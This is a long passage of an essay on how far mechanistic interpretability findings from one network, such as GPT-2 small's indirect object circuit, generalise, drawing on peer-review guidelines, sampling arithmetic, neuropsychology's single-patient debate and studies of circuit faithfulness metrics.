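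The guide also includes two reviews of earlier submissions as examples of good practice. One is of a paper that proposed a learning algorithm and tested its improvements in one simulated task, a double pendulum. The reviewer leaned towards acceptance but wrote that it would have been better to show the comparison in several domains. In the other review, the reviewer leaned towards rejection, objected to a specific claim that the results did not support, and separately listed improvements that did not affect the score. A request for a second model that a paper's claim does not need would naturally go in such a list.

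ICLR also gave authors more time to respond than NeurIPS, which allows only a few days for a first response. Discussion of ICLR's 2026 submissions ran for about three weeks, from November 11 to December 3, 2025, and authors could revise their papers during that time. ICML allowed two weeks for its 2026 discussion and limited each of the three rounds of messages to 5,000 characters.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the rule that suits single-model studies best. Its *Acceptance Criteria* require that accurate and convincing evidence support the claims and that some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. If the claims go further than the evidence, authors can run more experiments or narrow the claims. Narrowing them carries less risk than at a conference, because a well-supported claim about one network needs to interest only some readers.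 TMLR also gives some recognition to the follow-up work that reviewers ask for, through a Reproducibility Certification for papers that mainly reproduce published work but add something substantial, such as further analysis or new baselines.

### Weak criticisms in actual reviews

Reviewers probably make unjustified requests often enough to need rules against them. In *LAZYREVIEW: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what the ACL guidelines call lazy thinking, which means dismissing a paper on a superficial rule of thumb instead of analysing it thoroughly. They used GPT-4 to extract 1,776 passages that might qualify from the "weaknesses" sections of 684 reviews of 476 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review in 2022. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience labelled 500 of the passages, a more senior researcher settled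 their disagreements, and a language model trained on this material labelled the rest.

The labels cover 16 kinds of lazy thinking. Fourteen come from the ACL Rolling Review guidelines of the time, including "not surprising", "not novel", "too simple" and "the authors could also do extra experiment X". The other two, which concern unfashionable methods and papers whose main product is a dataset, come from older conference guidance. Separate labels mark passages with no problem and passages that need more context.

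Asking for extra experiments was the most common kind of lazy thinking among the 500 passages, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. It was also the most common kind among the passages that the model labelled. One reviewer in the dataset recommended "experiments on more datasets" to make the evaluation more comprehensive. Most of the passages were one sentence long, which leaves little room to explain why a claim needs the extra evidence.

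Even experienced reviewers found it hard to decide which rule a comment broke. Purkayastha and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the two annotators agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 with the official 2022 guidelines. Fuller descriptions raised it to 0.38, and worked examples raised it to 0.52 on a new set of passages. The annotators agreed well about which comments were harmless and mainly had trouble telling the faults apart. Authors and reviewers are unlikely to do better with the same text, because they have a stake in the outcome.

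The annotators saw the review but usually not the paper. They could tell when a reviewer had given no reason for requesting an experiment, but not always whether the paper's claim depended on it. Some requests labelled as lazy may therefore have been correct but badly explained. The dataset is better evidence that reviewers omit their reasons than that the experiments were unnecessary.

It also cannot show how often reviewers ask interpretability researchers for more models. It covers one year of NLP reviews, and its label for extra experiments groups models with datasets, prompts and other additions. GPT-4 selected the passages, so a label's frequency among them does not measure how common it is in all reviews.

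Reviewers can ask for more even when a paper tests many models. In one review that the researchers used in their instructions to language models, the paper had tested 28 models from eight families on language tasks. The reviewer praised this selection but expected at least three random seeds for each model, since language abilities can vary between training runs. That would have required at least 84 models. The same reviewer complained that the paper contained little or no qualitative analysis of why the effects occurred. A circuit study would supply that kind of explanation for one model, but reviewers would probably then complain that it covered too few models.

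At ACL's 2023 conference, authors could flag faults in the reviews they received, and they flagged 12.9% of all reviews. Purkayastha and colleagues note that "lazy thinking" was the most common issue, at 24.3% of those reported. Authors reported it in only about 5% of all reviews. ACL illustrates the category with comments such as "too simple" and "not SOTA" (short for "state of the art"), and there is no separate figure for requests for extra experiments. Authors complained most about reviews with low scores and long lists of reasons to reject, so disappointment may account for some of the reports.

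### Software that checks reviews

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tests whether software can catch these problems before authors see them. Its dataset comes from 100 reviews, half from ACL Rolling Review in 2022 and half from a 2024 NLP conference. The 1,309 sentences are labelled for 18 kinds of lazy thinking and seven kinds of vagueness, and one passage can have several labels. Requests for extra experiments were again among the most common problems, along with comments that the authors should have done something else.

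When the researchers simply asked language models to find the problems, the models scored below 25% on an accuracy measure that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching every case. Deciding whether an experiment is necessary takes an intermediate step of reasoning, and there were few labelled examples. The researchers therefore had a language model write ten yes-or-no questions for each type of problem and answer them for every passage, then trained a conventional classifier on the answers. This roughly doubled the score of the best system that used only a language model.

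Their main illustration is a direct request for more models. A reviewer called a paper's experiments weak because they covered only Google's Gemma and not other models such as GPT-4. The software matched the comment to the rules on extra experiments and closed models, then wrote feedback for the reviewer. According to the feedback, the abstract listed five models, including a version of GPT-4. If so, the reviewer had overlooked most of the evidence.

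In an experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues, people rewrote reviews with the help of such feedback, and the revised reviews had up to 92.4% fewer breaches of the guidelines than the originals. This does not show that the judgments in the revised reviews were more accurate. The feedback also allows justified requests. In the Gemma example, the reviewer can keep the objection if further experiments are essential, and is asked to name the claim that remains unsupported without them.

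## What one model can and cannot show

A study of one network can support some kinds of claim far better than others. Its authors may be making any of four:

1. This model works this way (an instance claim).
2. Such a mechanism can exist (an existence claim).
3. Models of this class work this way (a class claim).
4. This method finds mechanisms (a method claim).

Many papers make several of these claims at once, and the evidence for one may do little for another.

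### Instance claims and existence claims

An instance claim is about one set of weights, so the evidence for it must come from experiments on those weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an unusually full example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. It presents seven arguments that neurons which seemed to detect curves, each at a particular angle, really did.

Four of the arguments concerned the neurons' responses. The researchers generated images to excite the neurons as much as possible, and these images contained curves, as did the photographs that excited the neurons most. The neurons also responded to artificial curves at the expected angles. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. The other three arguments concerned the weights. The researchers could read a procedure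 for detecting curves from the connections into the neurons, and later neurons used the results to detect circles and spirals. When the researchers set weights by hand to carry out the same procedure, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

Olah and colleagues concede that the neurons they studied in InceptionV1 might occasionally respond to something else. Studying a second network would not have removed that doubt, because it concerns InceptionV1 itself. They also propose a general test of such claims: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights.

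Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard for instance claims than matching the model's output, because two programs can give the same answers by different steps. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" only if the intermediate values it predicts closely match the model's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score for the indirect object circuit compares only final outputs, so a good score does not show whether the intermediate steps are right.

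A single network can also settle an existence claim. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirrored one for dog heads that face right. The two inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them. A simpler network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training could produce anything so elaborate. If their analysis is correct, InceptionV1 shows that it can, even if many other networks lack the two pathways.

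How much an existence claim is worth depends on whether anyone doubted it. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, an article on the study of brain-damaged patients, puts the point in symbolic logic. Let $N(x)$ mean that case $x$ has a certain property. One confirmed case establishes

$$\exists x\, N(x)$$

and therefore refutes $\forall x\, \neg N(x)$, the claim that no case has the property. It does not imply $\forall x\, N(x)$, or even that most cases have it. The proof is important if people had believed the property to be impossible, but otherwise it is of limited use.

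By this standard, the backup heads in GPT-2 small are a valuable finding even if no other model has them, because they prove that ablation can hide a component's importance. The finding that three particular heads copy names is less valuable as an existence claim, because few people would have thought it impossible.

### Claims about a method

A successful case study is weak evidence for its method. The researchers may have chosen an easy behaviour, as Wang and colleagues said they did, and readers do not see the attempts that failed. Repeating the study on a second model would help somewhat, but if the behaviour is the same, the second attempt may be easy for the same reason. Studying different behaviours would test the method more rigorously, especially if the researchers reported how often it failed.

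The best test of an interpretability method is a network whose mechanism is already known, because researchers can then tell when an explanation is wrong. They can build such a network by writing an algorithm and setting a transformer's weights to carry it out. These networks may be tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on GPT-2. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot recover a simple mechanism that researchers built is unlikely to recover a messy one.

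### When two models have the same circuit

A claim about a class of models requires a defined class, a sample of models from it, and a way to tell whether each model has the circuit. The last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott (2025) imagines reviewing a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", which connect adjectives to their nouns, as heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, the smallest model in its family. Trott asks what a reader should then expect of a copy trained from a different seed. There is no reason to expect the same head numbers, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. If the result applies to other models, it must do so in a more abstract form.

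Trott draws on neuroscience, where researchers compare brains that are never identical, to suggest five ways in which circuits in different models may correspond. The table illustrates them with hypothetical claims about the name movers, the attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the indirect object's name.

| Correspondence | What the circuits share | Possible claim about name movers |
|---|---|---|
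| Functional | The job they do | Each model has heads that copy the right name |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | The heads are in the last quarter of the layers |
| Developmental | When they form in training | The heads form after about the same amount of text |
| Relational | Their links to other components | Other heads steer them away from the repeated name |
| Configurational | Their geometry in the weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space |

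Models can correspond in one of these ways but not in another. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in several Pythia models and found that they formed at about the same time but in different layers. A reviewer who asks whether a circuit "exists" in another model may therefore get opposite answers depending on which correspondence the researchers tested.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same. He does not require the other four, but he thinks agreement on them makes the match more plausible. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, do well on four of the five. They do the same job in models of various sizes, form at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths, and by definition work with a previous-token head. He knows of no study of the fifth, configuration.

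Trott also suggests that induction heads are so widespread because their job concerns sequences of tokens, which are what a language model processes, and directly helps to predict the next token. Researchers began the work on indirect object identification with a human concept, taken from grammar, but they did not find induction heads that way. By his reasoning, the parts of the indirect object identification circuit that detect repetition are better candidates for a class claim than the full circuit of 26 heads.

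### Testing whether two explanations are equivalent

Two research groups may describe similar circuits in different words, or different circuits in similar words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that avoids this problem because it doesn't require stating either model's algorithm. They treat two explanations as equivalent if the same models fit both. They compare sets of models because one circuit can fit several explanations, and vice versa.

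To compare models A and B on a task, the researchers first create variants of each by altering components outside its circuit. Those components do not matter for the task, so every variant should still use the original algorithm. The researchers then take a variant of A and measure how well a linear transformation can convert its activations into those of another variant of A, and into those of a variant of B. If the other variant of A is at least as close, the comparison scores 1, and otherwise it scores 0. They repeat the comparison starting from B, add the two scores, and run the whole procedure $n$ times. If the total is $s$, the measure they call congruity is

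$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If A and B use the same algorithm, a variant of A should be closer to other variants of A than to variants of B only about half the time. Each round then scores 1 on average, and congruity is close to 1. If variants are always closer to their own group, each round scores 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and turned each into 100 transformers with different designs and weights. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting models. Congruity therefore also reflected how closely the algorithms were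 related.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object task. Earlier studies had concluded that models within each family share a circuit and that the two families' circuits differ. Congruity was consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were more congruent with GPT-2 models than expected, and they can only guess why.

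With such a test, researchers could apply the findings of a single-model study to more models. Sun and Toneva argue that if a small model and a large one are equivalent on a task, researchers need only interpret the small one. By their measure, Pythia-160M could stand in for Pythia-2.8B on the indirect object task, although the larger model has more than 17 times as many parameters.

The test saves the work of explaining the second circuit but not the work of finding it, because creating the variants requires knowing which components are outside the circuit in both models. If the published circuit omits something important, the variants may no longer use the original algorithm. This is a concern for GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues' completeness tests showed that something was missing from the circuit. The test also assumes that linear transformations capture the relevant similarities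 between activations, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this may fail if the activations have a more complicated geometry.

### The universality hypothesis

Claims about a whole class of models would be much easier to support if universality holds, that is, if similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues proposed universality as one of three "speculative claims" about neural networks.

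Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image-recognition networks with different architectures. They also found neurons in all four that detect a boundary between coarse and fine detail, which can indicate the edge of an object against a blurred background. They called this evidence anecdotal. It covered a few simple visual features, and they did not know whether these were typical or exceptional.

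They also said that better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features carefully, show that those exact features form in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them, which amounts to a case study in every model. Other researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated, but two correlated neurons may detect different things. For example, a fur detector and a detector of dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs.

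Olah and colleagues thought that if universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a sort of periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to focus on a few models especially important to society "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared this to biology in a world where each species' cells had completely different parts, so biologists might study only a few important species. They also considered a middle case, where some lessons transfer between models and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

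If the universality hypothesis is mostly true, one careful study teaches researchers about many models, so the choice of model matters little. If it is mostly false, researchers have to study models individually, but the choice matters a great deal, and months of work on GPT-2 small are hard to justify. A researcher who defends a study of GPT-2 small as a contribution to understanding language models is therefore relying on at least some universality.

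### Objections to seeking general claims

Some researchers might reply that they never meant to make general claims. In Trott's terms, their work is idiographic (about individual cases), not nomothetic (about general laws). Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field gives this reply some support. They say a mechanistic explanation traces the chain of causes inside a model from input to output, and they contrast this with explanation by general laws.

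Trott replies that most of the field does want general claims, and he cites Olah and colleagues' argument that universality would make interpretability research more tractable. His reply is compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because an explanation can consist entirely of causes inside one network without settling how many other networks it fits.

Another objection is that researchers will no longer need to generalise from one model, such as GPT-2, to others once software can quickly find the circuits in any new model. Trott answers that they would still need a vocabulary for comparing the many circuits they had described. He adds that a theory of which models share mechanisms is worth having for its own sake, as a sign that the field understands what makes models alike.

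This is a good answer for scientific purposes, but it leaves the practical objection largely unanswered, because someone who needs to know about one model could run the software on that model and ignore the theory. The stronger reply is that the objection depends on the software working. That is a claim about a method, and to support it researchers would have to test the software on many models, including some with known mechanisms.

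Trott also considers the view that function alone determines whether two circuits are the same, which would make his other correspondences unnecessary. He agrees that function is probably the only strict requirement, and notes that in evolution, too, different systems often perform the same function in different ways. But if two circuits with the same function form at different stages of training, the difference in timing may show how a model's design shapes its mechanisms.

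### How much two more models add

Reviewers often ask for one or two additional models. A short calculation shows how little this can do for a class claim. Suppose that a share $p$ of some population of models has a circuit, and that researchers draw $n$ models at random. The probability that all $n$ have the circuit is $p^n$. If $p$ were so low that this probability was under 5%, an unbroken run of successes would be surprising, and by the usual convention researchers could reject that value of $p$. The lowest value they cannot reject is the 95% lower bound:

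$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models tested, all with the circuit | 95% lower bound on the share with it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Adding two models to a single-model study raises the lower bound on the share of models with the circuit from 5% to 37%, which is still compatible with most models lacking it. Testing three models therefore justifies using "language models" in a paper's title only slightly more than testing one does, though reviewers may be much more comfortable with three.

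Even these figures are too high, because researchers usually define the circuit by what they found in the first model. That model was certain to have it, so it should not count as a test. If we exclude it, a study of one model gives no lower bound, and a study of three gives 22%.

A negative result from one model can show much more than a positive one. If the claim is that every model in the class has the circuit, one model without it refutes the claim, provided the researchers did not simply miss it. The weaker claim that most models have the circuit can survive such an exception. If nine out of ten randomly chosen models have it, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of the class that has it is about 61%, which is still a majority.

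The calculation assumes that researchers know nothing in advance about how much models vary. Suppose instead that a researcher is sure a circuit is present either in every model of a class or in only one in ten, and considers the two equally likely. If the researcher then finds the circuit in two new models, the probability that every model has it rises from 50% to about 99%, because this result was certain under the first possibility and had a 1% chance under the second. Two models provide such strong evidence only because the researcher had already ruled out everything in between. People may disagree about whether two extra models are worthwhile because they disagree about whether such an assumption is reasonable.

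### Why the available models are not a random sample

The calculation also assumes that researchers draw models at random from the population, which nobody can do for language models in general. Trott points out that companies and laboratories train models for their own commercial or scientific reasons, and seldom to cover the range of possible designs. Circuit researchers can use only models whose weights they can access. Anything that makes a developer more likely to release a model, such as its size or age, could also affect its mechanisms.

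It is unclear what population of models a single-model study samples from. It could be the models that exist now, the models people use, or all the models someone could train. Trott compares the problem to psychology, where researchers long drew conclusions about people in general from samples dominated by English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. Psychologists could at least describe the population their samples failed to represent, whereas interpretability researchers have not agreed on what a representative sample of language models would contain.

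Models from the same family are not independent, so including more of them in a sample adds little information about other families. Pythia's ten models are ten useful cases for a claim about Pythia, but they may be worth little more than one for a claim about language models in general.

Random sampling is more realistic for narrow classes of models. Researchers who train the same architecture on the same data with many random seeds get a fair sample of what that training procedure produces, so the lower bounds apply directly. Such sets of models are rare, so Trott recommends using the Pythia models and OLMo 2, another openly documented family, and calls for more open models with controlled training.

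### The dispute over single patients

Neuropsychologists have had a very similar argument. They try to infer how the healthy mind works from what people can no longer do after brain damage, and in the 1980s they disagreed about whether to study patients individually or in groups. Caramazza and McCloskey (1988) argued for studying them individually in *The case for single-patient studies*, and McCloskey and Caramazza (1988) answered their critics in *Theory and methodology in cognitive neuropsychology*. Brain damage differs from one patient to the next, so a group average may not describe any patient in the group.

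The case for studying single patients depended on what its defenders called the universality assumption. Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, quote a later statement by Caramazza and Coltheart that there is "no qualitative variation" in cognitive architecture among people without brain damage. If two patients had the same system before their injuries, researchers can learn something about everybody by studying either one carefully. In the sampling calculation, this assumption means the share must be either 0% or 100%, so one case is enough.

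A further assumption, transparency, holds that a damaged mind is the normal one with a local part missing or altered. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, thought this plainly false, because brain areas are so closely connected that damage to one changes how others work. They described a patient, RV, who was slow to take in complex shapes made of filled squares in a grid. The extra time for complex shapes disappeared when the researchers removed the grid lines. Covering the shapes with random marks did not bring the problem back, which counted against the obvious explanation that the lines overloaded a damaged mechanism for detecting visual features. Kosslyn and Intriligator suggested that a healthy system for tracking locations was compensating for a slowed system for recognising shapes, which it could do only when a grid marked out the locations.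 The backup heads in GPT-2 small pose the same difficulty for ablation.

Kosslyn and Intriligator argued that evidence from patients can rule out some theories of the normal mind but is unlikely to establish one by itself. They said researchers should combine it with computational models and facts about the brain.

Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) defended group studies in *The case against the case against group studies*, denying that only single patients can support conclusions about normal function. They saw little use in choosing between groups and individuals, and more in asking how researchers should form abstractions from their cases. Trott asks much the same question about head numbers. *Cognitive neuropsychology is more than single-case studies* (1993) makes the stronger claim that groups are the best way to study whether the mind consists of separate modules. It also recommends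 comparing different populations by various methods, in case a patient's brain has reorganised itself.

Bartolomeo and colleagues value single-case studies but illustrate their danger with the example of Leonardo Botallo, a Renaissance surgeon. In 1564 he announced that he had discovered a channel in the heart, clearly visible in calves, pigs and dogs and somewhat smaller in humans. He had probably seen a real structure that normally disappears after birth but had persisted in the few hearts he examined. He mistook it for part of normal adult anatomy, and looking more carefully at the same hearts would not have corrected him.

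Healthy brains also vary. Most people who try to mark the middle of a line place the mark slightly too far left. In one study that Bartolomeo and colleagues describe, three participants erred to the right, and a tract connecting the frontal and parietal lobes was larger in their left hemispheres, while in the others it was larger in the right. Coltheart nevertheless concludes in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* that universality and the other assumptions behind single-patient research remain defensible, though researchers still disagreed after three decades of argument.

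Interpretability researchers have better access to their subjects than neuropsychologists. They can read every activation exactly, undo any damage they cause, and repeat an experiment on identical copies. They can therefore check directly whether other components compensate for the damage, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the backup heads. But this access to one model does not show whether other models work the same way. People share a species and an evolutionary history, which gives some reason to expect similar brains, while two language models may differ in architecture and training data.

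Many neuropsychologists have since turned to case series, in which they study several patients individually and then compare them. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, warn that the choice of patients, including how alike they are, limits what researchers can conclude from such a series. The choice of models limits what researchers can conclude from a series of sibling models in the same way.

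## Testing a circuit on other data and with other measures

Researchers can also test a finding on the same model by changing the inputs or the way they score the explanation. Both kinds of test have changed what researchers believe about models they had already studied, including GPT-2 small and its indirect object circuit.

### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed early on that what a neuron seems to detect can depend on the dataset. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer, a common way to guess what a neuron detects. In the first dataset, 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, so it seemed to detect song titles. In a Wikipedia dataset, the top sentences for the same neuron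 began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences from four datasets, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences but only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

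BERT represents sentences with similar meanings by similar vectors, and the vectors from each dataset occupy their own region. The sentences in one dataset that lie furthest in any direction are likely to be near each other, so they tend to share a topic even if the direction means nothing in other datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns as often in random directions as in neurons, and they recommend testing every interpretation of a neuron or direction on several datasets. This problem was less of a threat to Olah and colleagues' case for curve detectors in InceptionV1, because they also used artificial images and worked out from the weights how the network detects curves.

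### Prompts that should break the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues tested prompts that repeat both names, where their algorithm of discarding repeated names should fail, but only on the full model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested such prompts on both the full model and the circuit alone.

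They used 200 prompts of each kind. The DoubleIO prompts add a remark such as "Mary was happy", so each name appears twice. The TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times and John twice. The right answer is still "Mary". Even a version of the algorithm that discards only the most frequent name would answer "John" to the TripleIO prompts.

| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
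|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit predicted the right name almost every time, but it gave that name a much bigger lead than the model it was supposed to explain. On the TripleIO prompts, the full model made "Mary" about 3.4 times as probable as "John", and the circuit made it about 24 times as probable. Someone who measured only the circuit's accuracy might have missed this difference and concluded that the circuit generalises perfectly.

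Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the test itself and called the effect S2 Hacking, after "S2", their label for the second mention of the subject. The circuit includes each head only at specified positions in the sentence. It includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John", because the original prompts repeat no other name. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with averages, including these heads' outputs at the second "Mary". The later heads therefore receive the information that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so they suppress "John", which happens to be correct.

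In the full model, both repetitions reach the later heads. One of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from a name, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John". Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually answers correctly.

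Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to look for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten more connections than the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit needed 20 more, all carrying information from the extra mentions of Mary. These circuits reproduced 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. They report that 92% and 85% of the connections overlap with the original circuit, but these percentages follow from their method, which built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one. Their measurements of every head's effect on the new prompts are better evidence for reuse, because the same name movers and S-inhibition heads stood out.

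The list of heads in Wang and colleagues' explanation therefore holds up well, but the three-step algorithm does not, because it describes what the heads do when only one name is repeated. When two names are repeated, the algorithm doesn't specify which one GPT-2 small should suppress. The order of the names seems to matter, since the model did better when the indirect object came first, and one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of that mechanism to future work. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which traces circuits through learned features instead of whole heads, largely confirms the roles of the heads on the original prompts but finds subtle differences when the first two names swap places.

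### Different circuits for the same computation

If new inputs produce a different circuit, the model may be using a different mechanism, or the search may be picking out different parts of the same one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing only how common the words in a prompt were.

Their main task was copying. A prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text and added a mixed control condition. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with an automated method that goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. They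 ran three searches per condition in each model, each with new prompts, and found 75 circuits in total.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band, so most of the difference came from repeating the search. The additional difference between bands was small but statistically reliable in all five models.

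The band used in the search made little difference to what the circuits did. Connections selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also replaced the activations for one band with those for another, and the four larger models still copied the right word at least 94% of the time. They use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure but do much the same thing.

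In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to circuit size, because the rarer-word circuits were larger and included most of the connections in the common-word circuits. The pattern did not hold for a second task, subject-verb agreement, although circuits for that task also worked well across word-frequency bands.

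A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by using a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of them, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other in these models, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

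The search may still miss subtler differences because it keeps or removes each connection at every position in the prompt at once. The extra connections in the DoubleIO circuit link the same heads as connections in the original circuit, but at a different word, so the search would probably not distinguish the two circuits.

Neither overlap nor difference in components is enough to settle whether two circuits perform the same computation. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that most of the components for indirect object identification also help name the colour of an object described earlier in the prompt. Makou and colleagues also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same name mover head can carry quite different signals for different sentence templates.

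### How the test changes the score

Faithfulness scores depend on choices that papers often mention only briefly. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then changed one choice at a time and rescored the indirect object circuit, which had scored 87% in the original study.

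- **What to ablate:** Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially.
- **What to put in its place:** Values from a single prompt with unrelated names gave lower scores than averages over many such prompts, though the drop was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- **Where to ablate:** Ablating the rest of the network at every word, without regard to the positions specified in the circuit, lowered the score.

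The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with specific connections at specific positions, gave a median well above 100%. Variengien's earlier, stricter test also allowed only the connections in the published diagram, and it gave about 50%.

The order of the arithmetic matters as well. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then took the ratio:

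$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} = \frac{2}{2.25} \approx 89\%$$

Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. The ratio can be enormous on any prompt where the model barely distinguishes the names, which probably explains why Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

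*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit matches its model worst. Using a million random pairs of a prompt and a corrupted prompt that supplied the replacement values, it measured how far the circuit's next-word probabilities were from the model's. The worst cases were far worse than the average for the indirect object circuit and for a circuit that completes Python documentation. They were less severe for a third circuit, which picks a number greater than the one in the prompt.

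A looser test can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. Makou and colleagues kept only the connections shared by all five of their conditions. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the test also restored every other outgoing connection from the same components. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, restricting the test to specific connections raised the score. These opposite results mean that no simple rule can convert one method's scores into another's.

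Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its weights were set by software that translates a program directly into a transformer, rather than by training. One connection carries only information about each character's position. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information and breaks the model, so the connection appears essential. Neither result is wrong, because the first test treats the position information as given and the second requires the circuit to include it.

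An earlier study compared the results of three automated search methods with the circuit found by setting activations to zero, although the methods themselves replaced activations with values from other prompts. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit based on the same ablation as the methods and had all three score individual connections, the methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

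### How many explanations fit

More than one explanation may pass even when the task and the test are fixed. Most networks have too many candidate explanations to check, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to list them.

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

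They then interpreted each of these circuits by assigning every neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, and Méloux and colleagues also tried this approach. They tested two algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An algorithm passed if changing one of its intermediate values had the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding neurons. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different places.

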